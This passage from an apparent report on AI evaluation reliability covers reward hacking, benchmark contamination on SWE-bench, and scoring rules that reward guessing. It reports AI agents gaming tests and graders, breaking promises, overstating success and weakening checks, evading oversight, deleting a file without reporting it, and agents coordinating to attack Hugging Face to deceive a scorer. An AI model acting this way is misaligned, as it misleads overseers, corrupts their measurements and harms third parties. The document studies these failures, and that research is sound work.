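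Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and completing the task. Some documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. Others swapped these preferences. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

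| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was either the most honest or the most dishonest, depending on what it believed about the grader. Someone who tested it only when it expected a reward for honesty would have found it more honest than the early one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, produced a similar pattern.

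Training that rewards hacking appears to strengthen a model's tendency to adopt the grader's preferred style. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they routinely altered the tests. In the model based on gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, the average shift towards the preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than those specific hacks.

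This is the most direct evidence that training can shift a model towards favouring its grader, but it comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The team tested their method by building models to favour one authority and checking whether it could identify which one. It usually could, but on three of four evaluations it failed to show that the model built to please users put them ahead of the grader. It is also unclear how much of the effect survives safety training.

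### How often models cheat

Estimates of cheating vary widely, partly because researchers define it differently. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), one of the largest audits, was run by the security company Dreadnode. It gave 22 models 23 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the solver has to break into a system and find a hidden string of characters. Each model attempted each puzzle under three sets of instructions, which produced 1,518 transcripts. Another model and a program checked every transcript, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

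Under neutral instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were not evidence of hacking skill. Some of the cheating consisted of looking up published solutions, which those instructions had not prohibited. It is debatable how much blame the models deserve for this, but the score is misleading as a measure of skill either way. When the instructions listed the prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure, the share of attempts that involved cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more after a warning.

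Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating more strictly. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) counts an action as cheating only if it falls outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. Every model AISI examined sometimes tried to cheat on the institute's cybersecurity evaluations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports rates of 12.6 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Asking the models afterwards was of limited use, because they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand, and to their knowledge no cheating has inflated the institute's published results. Careful testers can therefore keep their scores accurate, but the checking delays the results.

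Cheating can make a measurement unreliable even when evaluators check for it carefully. In June 2026 the independent evaluator METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR (2026) found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Counting cheated attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, based on the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

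*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) is a wider survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. It cites an audit by Cursor, a maker of programming tools, of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench. An auditor model judged that in 63 percent of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The survey also reproduces a 2025 experiment by METR in which a model hacked 80 percent of the time under the original instructions. Asking it not to reward hack reduced this to 70 percent, but asking it to use only methods the designer probably intended raised it to 95 percent.

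More capable models do not consistently cheat more. Rogero found two studies in which they generally did, though one developer's models were an exception in each, and a third in which more capable models cheated less. AISI saw no clear trend and concluded that training methods have a large influence.

Most of these rates come from tests, where there is a score to win and often a hidden answer to find. The behaviour also occurs in ordinary use, although there are fewer such incentives. According to Rogero, the research organisation Transluce examined real sessions with coding agents and found high rates of agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work. It classed nearly 2 percent of the sessions as severe. That is far below the rates on hard tests, but a company that runs thousands of sessions a day would regularly see severe cases.

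### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of those agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

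A set-up error gave many of the agents impossible tasks. Within hours the group had a way to produce the answers the benchmark asked for, but the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they did not expect to pass. They then spent much of their effort finding out how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer, and stealing solutions seems to have mattered less.

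These agents already had a way to get the answers but were trying to secure the grader's approval, which is the behaviour Højmark and colleagues set out to measure. They did this even though, according to the investigators, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

Wijk and colleagues at METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had access to more than a thousand full transcripts. They inferred the motive largely from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their account, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. The incident does not show how often agents behave this way in normal work. An agent given an impossible task can score only by cheating, much like the small model in the *Kevin* project that could not write correct code.

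Training may have encouraged the behaviour. Rogero, drawing on a talk by OpenAI staff, says that OpenAI's models exploited one of its internal systems for more than two months before a crash in early July revealed it. Training continued throughout, and Rogero argues that it reinforced the habit of cooperating to find exploits. Training would be expected to have this effect if the exploits raised scores, but the independent investigation did not cover this earlier period.

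### Why some models cheat so much less

On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests that includes one for reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in training data.

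The table shows, for eight of the 20 models, the share of runs in which each cheated. The figures come from Gray Swan's site and from a Ukrainian report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
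| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the small differences at the top of the table may be due to chance, but the nearly eightyfold difference between top and bottom is far too large for that. All of these companies use reinforcement learning as standard practice, so it cannot by itself make frequent cheating inevitable. The three Google DeepMind models differ by a factor of almost eight, so company policy alone does not explain the variation either.

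The rate most likely depends heavily on decisions developers make during training, such as how thoroughly they check environments, whether they block known hacks and how they train the model to behave. The Qwen team's experiment showed the effect of one such decision. This dependence weakens the critics' argument if they mean that automatic grading must produce cheats, but not if they mean that grading rewards cheating unless someone prevents it. Prevention takes effort, and a benchmark score does not show whether a developer has made that effort. A company that released a model with a rate above 50 percent may not have measured the problem or may have had other priorities, and Gray Swan's results do not show which.

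Penalties for visible cheating could also produce a low rate by teaching a model to hide its cheating. Gray Swan counts careless or unauthorised actions, such as the deleted file, so its figures are not directly comparable with AISI's or Dreadnode's.

### Whether the habit spreads

One experiment suggests that models that learn reward hacking on some tasks readily go on to worse hacks on others. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training models on examples of hacking that did minor harm. Their rate of successful hacking on tasks where it did serious harm then rose from 28 to 78 percent. In a separate test, training models only on tasks without oversight raised the rate at which they evaded oversight from 23 to 50 percent. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which makes this kind of spread easier.

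*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) reported that a model that learns to hack also becomes dishonest or hostile in unrelated situations. As Rogero summarises it, learning to hack greatly increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved. According to InternetUA, an August 2026 Anthropic study of reward-seeking also found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct.

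Others have had trouble reproducing the effect. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports an experiment in which models learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, without being told that the hacks existed, and showed no wider misconduct. It also describes AISI's attempt to reproduce Anthropic's result. AISI found some wider misconduct, but mostly on two of its tests, with rates of about 4 to 12 percent in the best cases and large differences between training runs. Neither experiment is conclusive, because both probably used less realistic environments than those Anthropic uses to train its products.

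The evidence that hacking leads to more hacking is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leads to broader misbehaviour. This broader effect may depend on how the model interprets hacking. Anthropic's researchers reduced it by telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, a technique they call inoculation prompting. The model still learned to hack, but was much less likely to misbehave in other ways. Rogero notes that the reasons for this are poorly understood and that later work has found the protection to be incomplete.

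## Public test questions and the case of SWE-bench

A model that never cheats can still get a misleading score if the test is public. Most benchmarks are public so that researchers can reproduce one another's results, but this also lets developers prepare models for the questions, deliberately or not. The best-documented case is SWE-bench, a family of programming tests built from bug reports on GitHub. It became the standard measure of AI programming after its release in 2023, and in 2026 OpenAI abandoned two versions of it within five months.

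### Leaks, practice and repeated attempts

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen without dishonesty, because developers collect much of their training text from the internet, where people post and discuss benchmark questions. A contaminated model tends to do better on those questions than on new ones of the same kind and difficulty.

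Developers can also train on tasks that resemble the test without using any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt called this "training on the test task" in a 2024 paper. Hardt warns that this extra practice can make a worse model score higher than a better one.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) released *SWE-bench* with 19,000 similar tasks for training, all from projects that the test did not use. They fine-tuned a small open model on about 10,000 of them. Before this, the model had mostly produced placeholders or unrelated code. Afterwards, it solved 91 test tasks when it was given the files that needed editing, as it had been in training, while Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 110. When a search program picked the files instead, the fine-tuned model solved 0.7 percent of the tasks and Claude 2 about 2 percent. This change in working conditions exposed the model's preparation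 in a way that new bug reports would not have.

Even without leaks or special practice, test scores become less reliable when developers keep adjusting their models to the test. If they keep whichever version scores best on 500 fixed tasks, its score will tend to overstate its ability, as in the best-of-25 example. The same thing happens across companies on a public ranking. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, counted 133 entries to the ranking for SWE-bench Verified, the best-known version of SWE-bench. If 133 systems each had a 70 percent chance of solving any given task, independently of one another, the best would score about 75 percent by luck alone. Real systems tend to fail on the same tasks, which reduces the effect, but a lead of a few points may still mean very little.

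### How SWE-bench sets and grades a task

Each task starts from a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) that the project's maintainers accepted. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

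The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, which averages about 438,000 lines, but not the tests. The model's changes must then pass every test that the original fix turned from failing to passing, and others that check whether anything else has broken.

At first there was little sign of contamination. Most models did about as well on issues resolved after the start of 2023 as on older ones. But they solved fewer than 5 percent of the tasks even when given the right files, so this comparison could have detected only a large effect.

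SWE-bench can also reject correct solutions, because programmers usually write the tests in a pull request to confirm one particular change and have no reason to make them accept every other solution that works. In 2024 OpenAI asked engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each, and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. The research group Epoch AI, on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, estimated that 5 to 10 percent of these still had errors, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

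### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the test. The company had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of these tasks.

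The most common flaw, found in 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, was a test that required an unstated detail of the original fix. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the description, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One task described a single problem in a mathematics library, but its tests covered all three that the original pull request had fixed.

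OpenAI deliberately audited tasks that its model found hard, so the 59.4 percent flaw rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16 percent of the 500. If those tasks were impossible to pass without inside knowledge and the rest were sound, an excellent programmer who had never seen the fixes would score about 84 percent. The best model had already scored 80.9 percent. The 84 percent limit is approximate because a lucky guess may satisfy some of the flawed tests and OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Still, developers seeking the last few points would have been rewarded increasingly for models that knew the unstated requirements, which a model learns most easily by seeing the fixes.

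OpenAI found signs of such knowledge. Its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the web framework Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. An experienced Django programmer might know that too, so this example alone does not prove the model had memorised the task.

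Stronger evidence came from an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they remembered. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model could recall. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check with human judges. Every model examined showed some recall on more than 65 percent of the tasks and recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18 percent.

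OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and said that improvements increasingly reflected models' exposure to the test. The audit partly supports this claim. It showed that models had seen some answers and that this could help them, but it did not measure how much this raised their scores.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended a successor that the data company Scale AI had designed to resist contamination. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) divides 1,865 tasks into three sets. The 731 public tasks and 858 secret ones come from projects whose licences make it legally awkward to use the code in commercial products. The other 276 come from start-ups' private code. The team excluded trivial fixes and added written requirements to each task so that models would not fail for lack of information.

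The best score on the public set rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Part of this rise came from the test conditions. The starting figure matches GPT-5's score at medium effort with a $2 cost limit, and GPT-5 scored 41.8 percent at high effort without that limit. A rise from about 42 to 80 percent in eight months is still very fast.

In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken. Five engineers per task independently reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*,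 the instructions for one task asked for a single space, but the hidden test expected two.

Some of the broken tasks were too lenient because their tests missed part of the requested change. Both reviews imply that, not counting those, roughly a quarter of the tasks had tests that could reject a correct solution. If a model could pass these tasks only by luck or inside knowledge, then without either it should have scored no more than about 76 percent. The best model was already above 80 percent.

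Copying is one likely reason. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its ranking of coding agents in June, after finding that some models copied the fix from the project's recorded history. It replaced the test with DeepSWE, a set of newly written tasks. That change alone raised OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, putting it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

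### Ability that faulty tests had hidden

Flawed tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that Scale AI and Reflection AI rechecked all 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. The total of 480 is much higher than OpenAI's, partly because 223 of the repairs changed only files that control the grading.

In one task, a program had to list the applications on a Mac. The hidden test required the name "Sample" for an application whose name could not be read, but the instructions led models to answer "Sample.app", and every system failed. After an instruction to remove ".app" was added, all five systems in the comparison solved the task. In other tasks, the old grader crashed if a model had correctly updated a particular file, and two models lost a total of 44 runs this way.

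On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4 percent. It failed only four, and each of those was solved by at least one other leading model. Faults in the test had therefore caused many of the earlier failures. But the new score still doesn't measure ability alone, because the published fixes are older than the models. The new procedure stops a model from looking them up during the test, but can't remove them from its memory. The repaired instructions also give more detail about what the tests will check.

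The engineers also found lenient tests, including one that accepted a storage function that did nothing. Even sound tests leave out much of what maintainers look for. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that 2024 and 2025 agents wrote and that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Unlike a human programmer, the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, so the result does not show that they could not produce acceptable work.

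### How much familiarity adds to a score

Researchers can estimate the effect of contamination by writing a new test that matches the old one as closely as possible. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems. The new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems written by people. Humans found it at least as easy as the original, solving an average of 4.4 problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 from GSM8k. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five did barely better than chance.

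Models' accuracy fell by up to 8 percent on the new problems. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to fall further, which suggests that they had memorised some of it. Several little-known models near the top of a public ranking did substantially worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time barely fell, and even Phi-2, which lost 6 percent, solved over half of the new problems. So memorisation had inflated some scores without replacing the ability to do arithmetic.

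GSM1k was modelled on work by Recht and colleagues, who built a new test for ImageNet in 2019. Models scored lower on that test too, but their ranking held. If they had mainly been exploiting quirks of the old images, the ones most heavily adjusted to those images should have dropped in the ranking. The stable ranking is good evidence for Hardt's defence of benchmarks. On GSM1k, scores fell much more for some families of models than for others, so the ranking was less secure.

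Both experiments are now old, but newer work still finds memorised questions. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which models named the right file to edit for up to 76 percent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with at most 53 percent of tasks from other projects. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had to fill in a missing wrong answer from a multiple-choice question. The models supplied its exact wording, which nobody can deduce, much more often for established benchmarks than for newly generated ones. Such recall does not show that a score is inflated, because a model may remember a question it could have solved anyway.

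Chen and colleagues measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified scores directly by disguising the projects. They reworded the reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote some of it without changing what it did. Three models lost between 6.0 and 11.2 points. A fourth lost 14.4, but the team had tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the loss. In one Django task, an agent reached the same fix in 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones.

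To check whether the disguise simply made tasks harder, the team applied it to 110 tasks newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. The model's score stayed at 17.3 percent. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the model solved only 19 of these tasks without the disguise, and a drop in the same proportion as on the old tasks would have been only four or five tasks. Most of the models tested were also small and cheap.

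Some of the points lost on the disguised version of the test reflect general knowledge of popular projects, which is useful to anyone who works on them. But for a company with private code, the score on the disguised version is the better guide.

It is less clear whether rankings still hold on new tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 new tasks written by engineers for Toptal, a company that supplies freelance experts. Three models have scores on both these tasks and the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro.

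| Model | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Its 51 "Hard" tasks | ExpertCrowd-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% | 46.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% | 40.0% |

Fable 5.1 is slightly ahead of Astra on the old tasks and 17 points behind on the new ones. The new tasks require much larger code changes, the graders give partial credit, the models ran with different software, and Toptal selected tasks that current leading models found difficult, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure contamination. Results also differ between newly written tests. Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are within a point of each other on DeepSWE and 24 points apart on Toptal's test. A buyer therefore can't assume that the ranking of today's coding models will hold from one test to the next, as the ranking of image recognition models did.

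### What the remedies cost

Keeping the questions secret is the obvious defence against leaks, but Truong, Wang and colleagues describe its drawbacks in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* Outsiders can't check whether a secret test measures what its owner says it does, and the owner may be selling services to the companies it ranks. The questions can also still leak, because testing a commercial model usually means sending every question to its developer's computers, where the company could record it. The paper recommends keeping the questions and answers private but publishing what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so, as the organisers of the American SAT exam do.

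That would help with trust, but it would not have revealed a test that expects two spaces instead of one. Someone has to read the tasks to find such faults, and OpenAI could do so with SWE-Bench Pro because the tasks were public. A secret test needs an independent auditor with full access. As a compromise, Toptal publishes 24 of its 100 tasks and withholds the rest. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95 percent, and held back a few extra problems in case the main set leaked. Delaying release lets outsiders check the problems, but only once the test is no longer of much use.

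New questions avoid leaks for a while, even if they are public. Several projects collect them automatically from recent bug reports, which is cheap but brings in the same kind of overly strict tests that spoiled SWE-bench. Questions written by experts are better but cost more. Toptal had 39 engineers working on tasks, but the final hundred came from only 17 of them. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,108 problems and ended up with 1,205. Replacing questions frequently also makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's. Neither secrecy nor new questions can correct for practice on similar tasks.

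In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, the software researcher Jatin Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would have to say how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests contain, and what checks there were for leaks. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would report a separate score for that part. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal tests. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 reported 73.1 percent on an internal programming benchmark without explaining what was in it, so nobody outside the company could check the figure.

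Developers already do some of this. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened three SWE-bench tests for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and excluded the suspicious problems from its headline figures. OpenAI published its audits but, as Ganhotra points out, did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so other developers could not use the audits to correct their own scores.

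The expense is modest by the industry's standards. Repairing SWE-Bench Pro took 23 engineers a total of 404 hours. Even at $200 an hour, their work would cost about $81,000, not counting the time of the team that ran the project. OpenAI reportedly spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for one ARC-AGI result. A bigger difficulty is that auditors disagree. The engineers rejected the complaint against 45 of the 200 tasks that automated checks had flagged. Publishing a list of unstated requirements would also show developers, and any model later trained on the list, exactly how to pass the flawed tasks, so the publisher would have to repair or remove those tasks at the same time.

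## Grading rules that reward guessing

A test with sound, unleaked questions can still encourage guessing through its marking scheme. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that admits ignorance scores no better than one that makes something up.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, argues that this rule helps explain why models hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

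### Why guessing pays

Under the usual rule, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and abstaining earns zero. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score whenever there is any chance of being right, even if that chance is one in 365, as with a random birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer. Their proof, which takes only a few lines, concerns an ideal test-taker. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Santosh Vempala, a co-author, described the work as "entirely theoretical".

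Grading by accuracy alone can hide a large difference in error rates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52 percent of the questions and got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong. On accuracy, o4-mini is two percentage points ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Deducting 0.05 points for each wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

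The same thing can happen during reinforcement learning. Suppose a model attempts a factual question eight times, answering correctly once, answering wrongly four times and saying "I don't know" three times. If the grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the weighting method described earlier gives all seven unsuccessful attempts the same negative weight, so training discourages admitting ignorance as much as inventing an answer. If the grader instead deducted 3 points for each wrong answer, each "I don't know" would get a weight of +0.83 and each wrong answer −0.98.

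### How the main benchmarks grade

Kalai and colleagues checked the grading of ten benchmarks that were prominent in mid-2025. Nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. They included MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields. On SWE-bench, an agent that reports it could not fix a bug gets the same score as one that submits a broken fix.

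The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, unhelpful replies score 3 or 4, and fair replies with problems such as factual errors score 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Model graders also sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics, which gives bluffing a further advantage.

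Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more hallucination tests will not help much, because a model that abstains when it should would still score lower on all the other tests than one that guesses. Their survey covered only ten benchmarks, but OpenAI and Google reported results on many of them when they released models. The survey shows that the tests reward guessing, but not how far developers train for that reward.

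### A penalty with a stated threshold

The alternative is to take off points for wrong answers. Suppose the test's designer wants models to answer only if they are more than *t* sure, where *t* is a probability. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is positive only if *p*, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold *t*. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3. A model with a 60 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it should abstain. The table shows other cases.

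| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the usual rule) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0.5 |

Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have also penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add two recommendations. The first is to state the threshold in the instructions for each question, so that a single model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. Examiners can check this by running the test at several thresholds. If the threshold isn't stated, a model that answers readily will win under a light penalty and one that often abstains will win under a heavy penalty, and developers will argue about which penalty is fair. The second recommendation is to build the penalty into benchmarks that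 developers already care about, such as SWE-bench.

### What current models do

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that Artificial Analysis released in November 2025. The benchmark penalises wrong answers. It originally had 6,000 questions, each with a short, exact answer, on 42 topics such as law, health and software. Models cannot search for information. The instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but they do not give the size of the penalty.

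Another model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50 percent. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate":

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers a model gave divided by the number of questions it did not answer correctly, including those it declined. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10, its hallucination rate is 50 percent, although only 10 of its 90 answers (about 11 percent) are wrong.

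The table gives the rates for four leading models in autumn 2026. The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. The first figure is for the release covered in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the other three are from the firm's October coverage of Gemini 4 Carbon.

| Model | Developer | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
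|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google DeepMind | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | High | 4% |

These companies sell to much the same customers and compete on much the same benchmarks, yet their rates differ by a factor of almost 15. The pressure to guess therefore does not determine how a model turns out. Carbon's caution also did not keep it from the top of the firm's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks, where it scored 60 and Opus 5.5 scored 59.

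Effort settings may explain part of the gap. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, which uses a revised set of questions, Carbon's rate is 4 percent at medium effort and 11 percent at high effort. But even 11 percent is far below the rates of the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

A model with a high hallucination rate can still be a good source of facts. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the same leaderboard with 79 percent accuracy and a net score of 67, so it answers about 12 percent of the questions wrongly and has a hallucination rate of about 57 percent. An imaginary model with 60 percent accuracy and Argon's hallucination rate of 4 percent would answer fewer than 2 percent wrongly, for a net score of about 58. Fable scores higher with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, but with a penalty of 3 the cautious model would lead by 55 to 43. Which model a buyer should prefer depends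 on how much damage a wrong answer does.

### Whether developers responded

If grading rules shape models, hallucination rates should fall once an influential test penalises wrong answers. AA-Omniscience, which penalises them, soon became influential. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis included it in version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, released in January 2026. By June, avoiding hallucinations on the test counted for 4 percent of the index and accuracy for 8 percent. In October, Artificial Analysis raised these weights to 5 and 10 percent.

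A weight of 5 percent can affect the ranking because the leading models' scores are close together. The difference between Carbon's and Opus 5.5's rates is worth about two points on the index, enough to account for Carbon's one-point lead.

Gemini 3 Pro topped AA-Omniscience in 2025, a result that The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes mainly to the model's accuracy. Its successor's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

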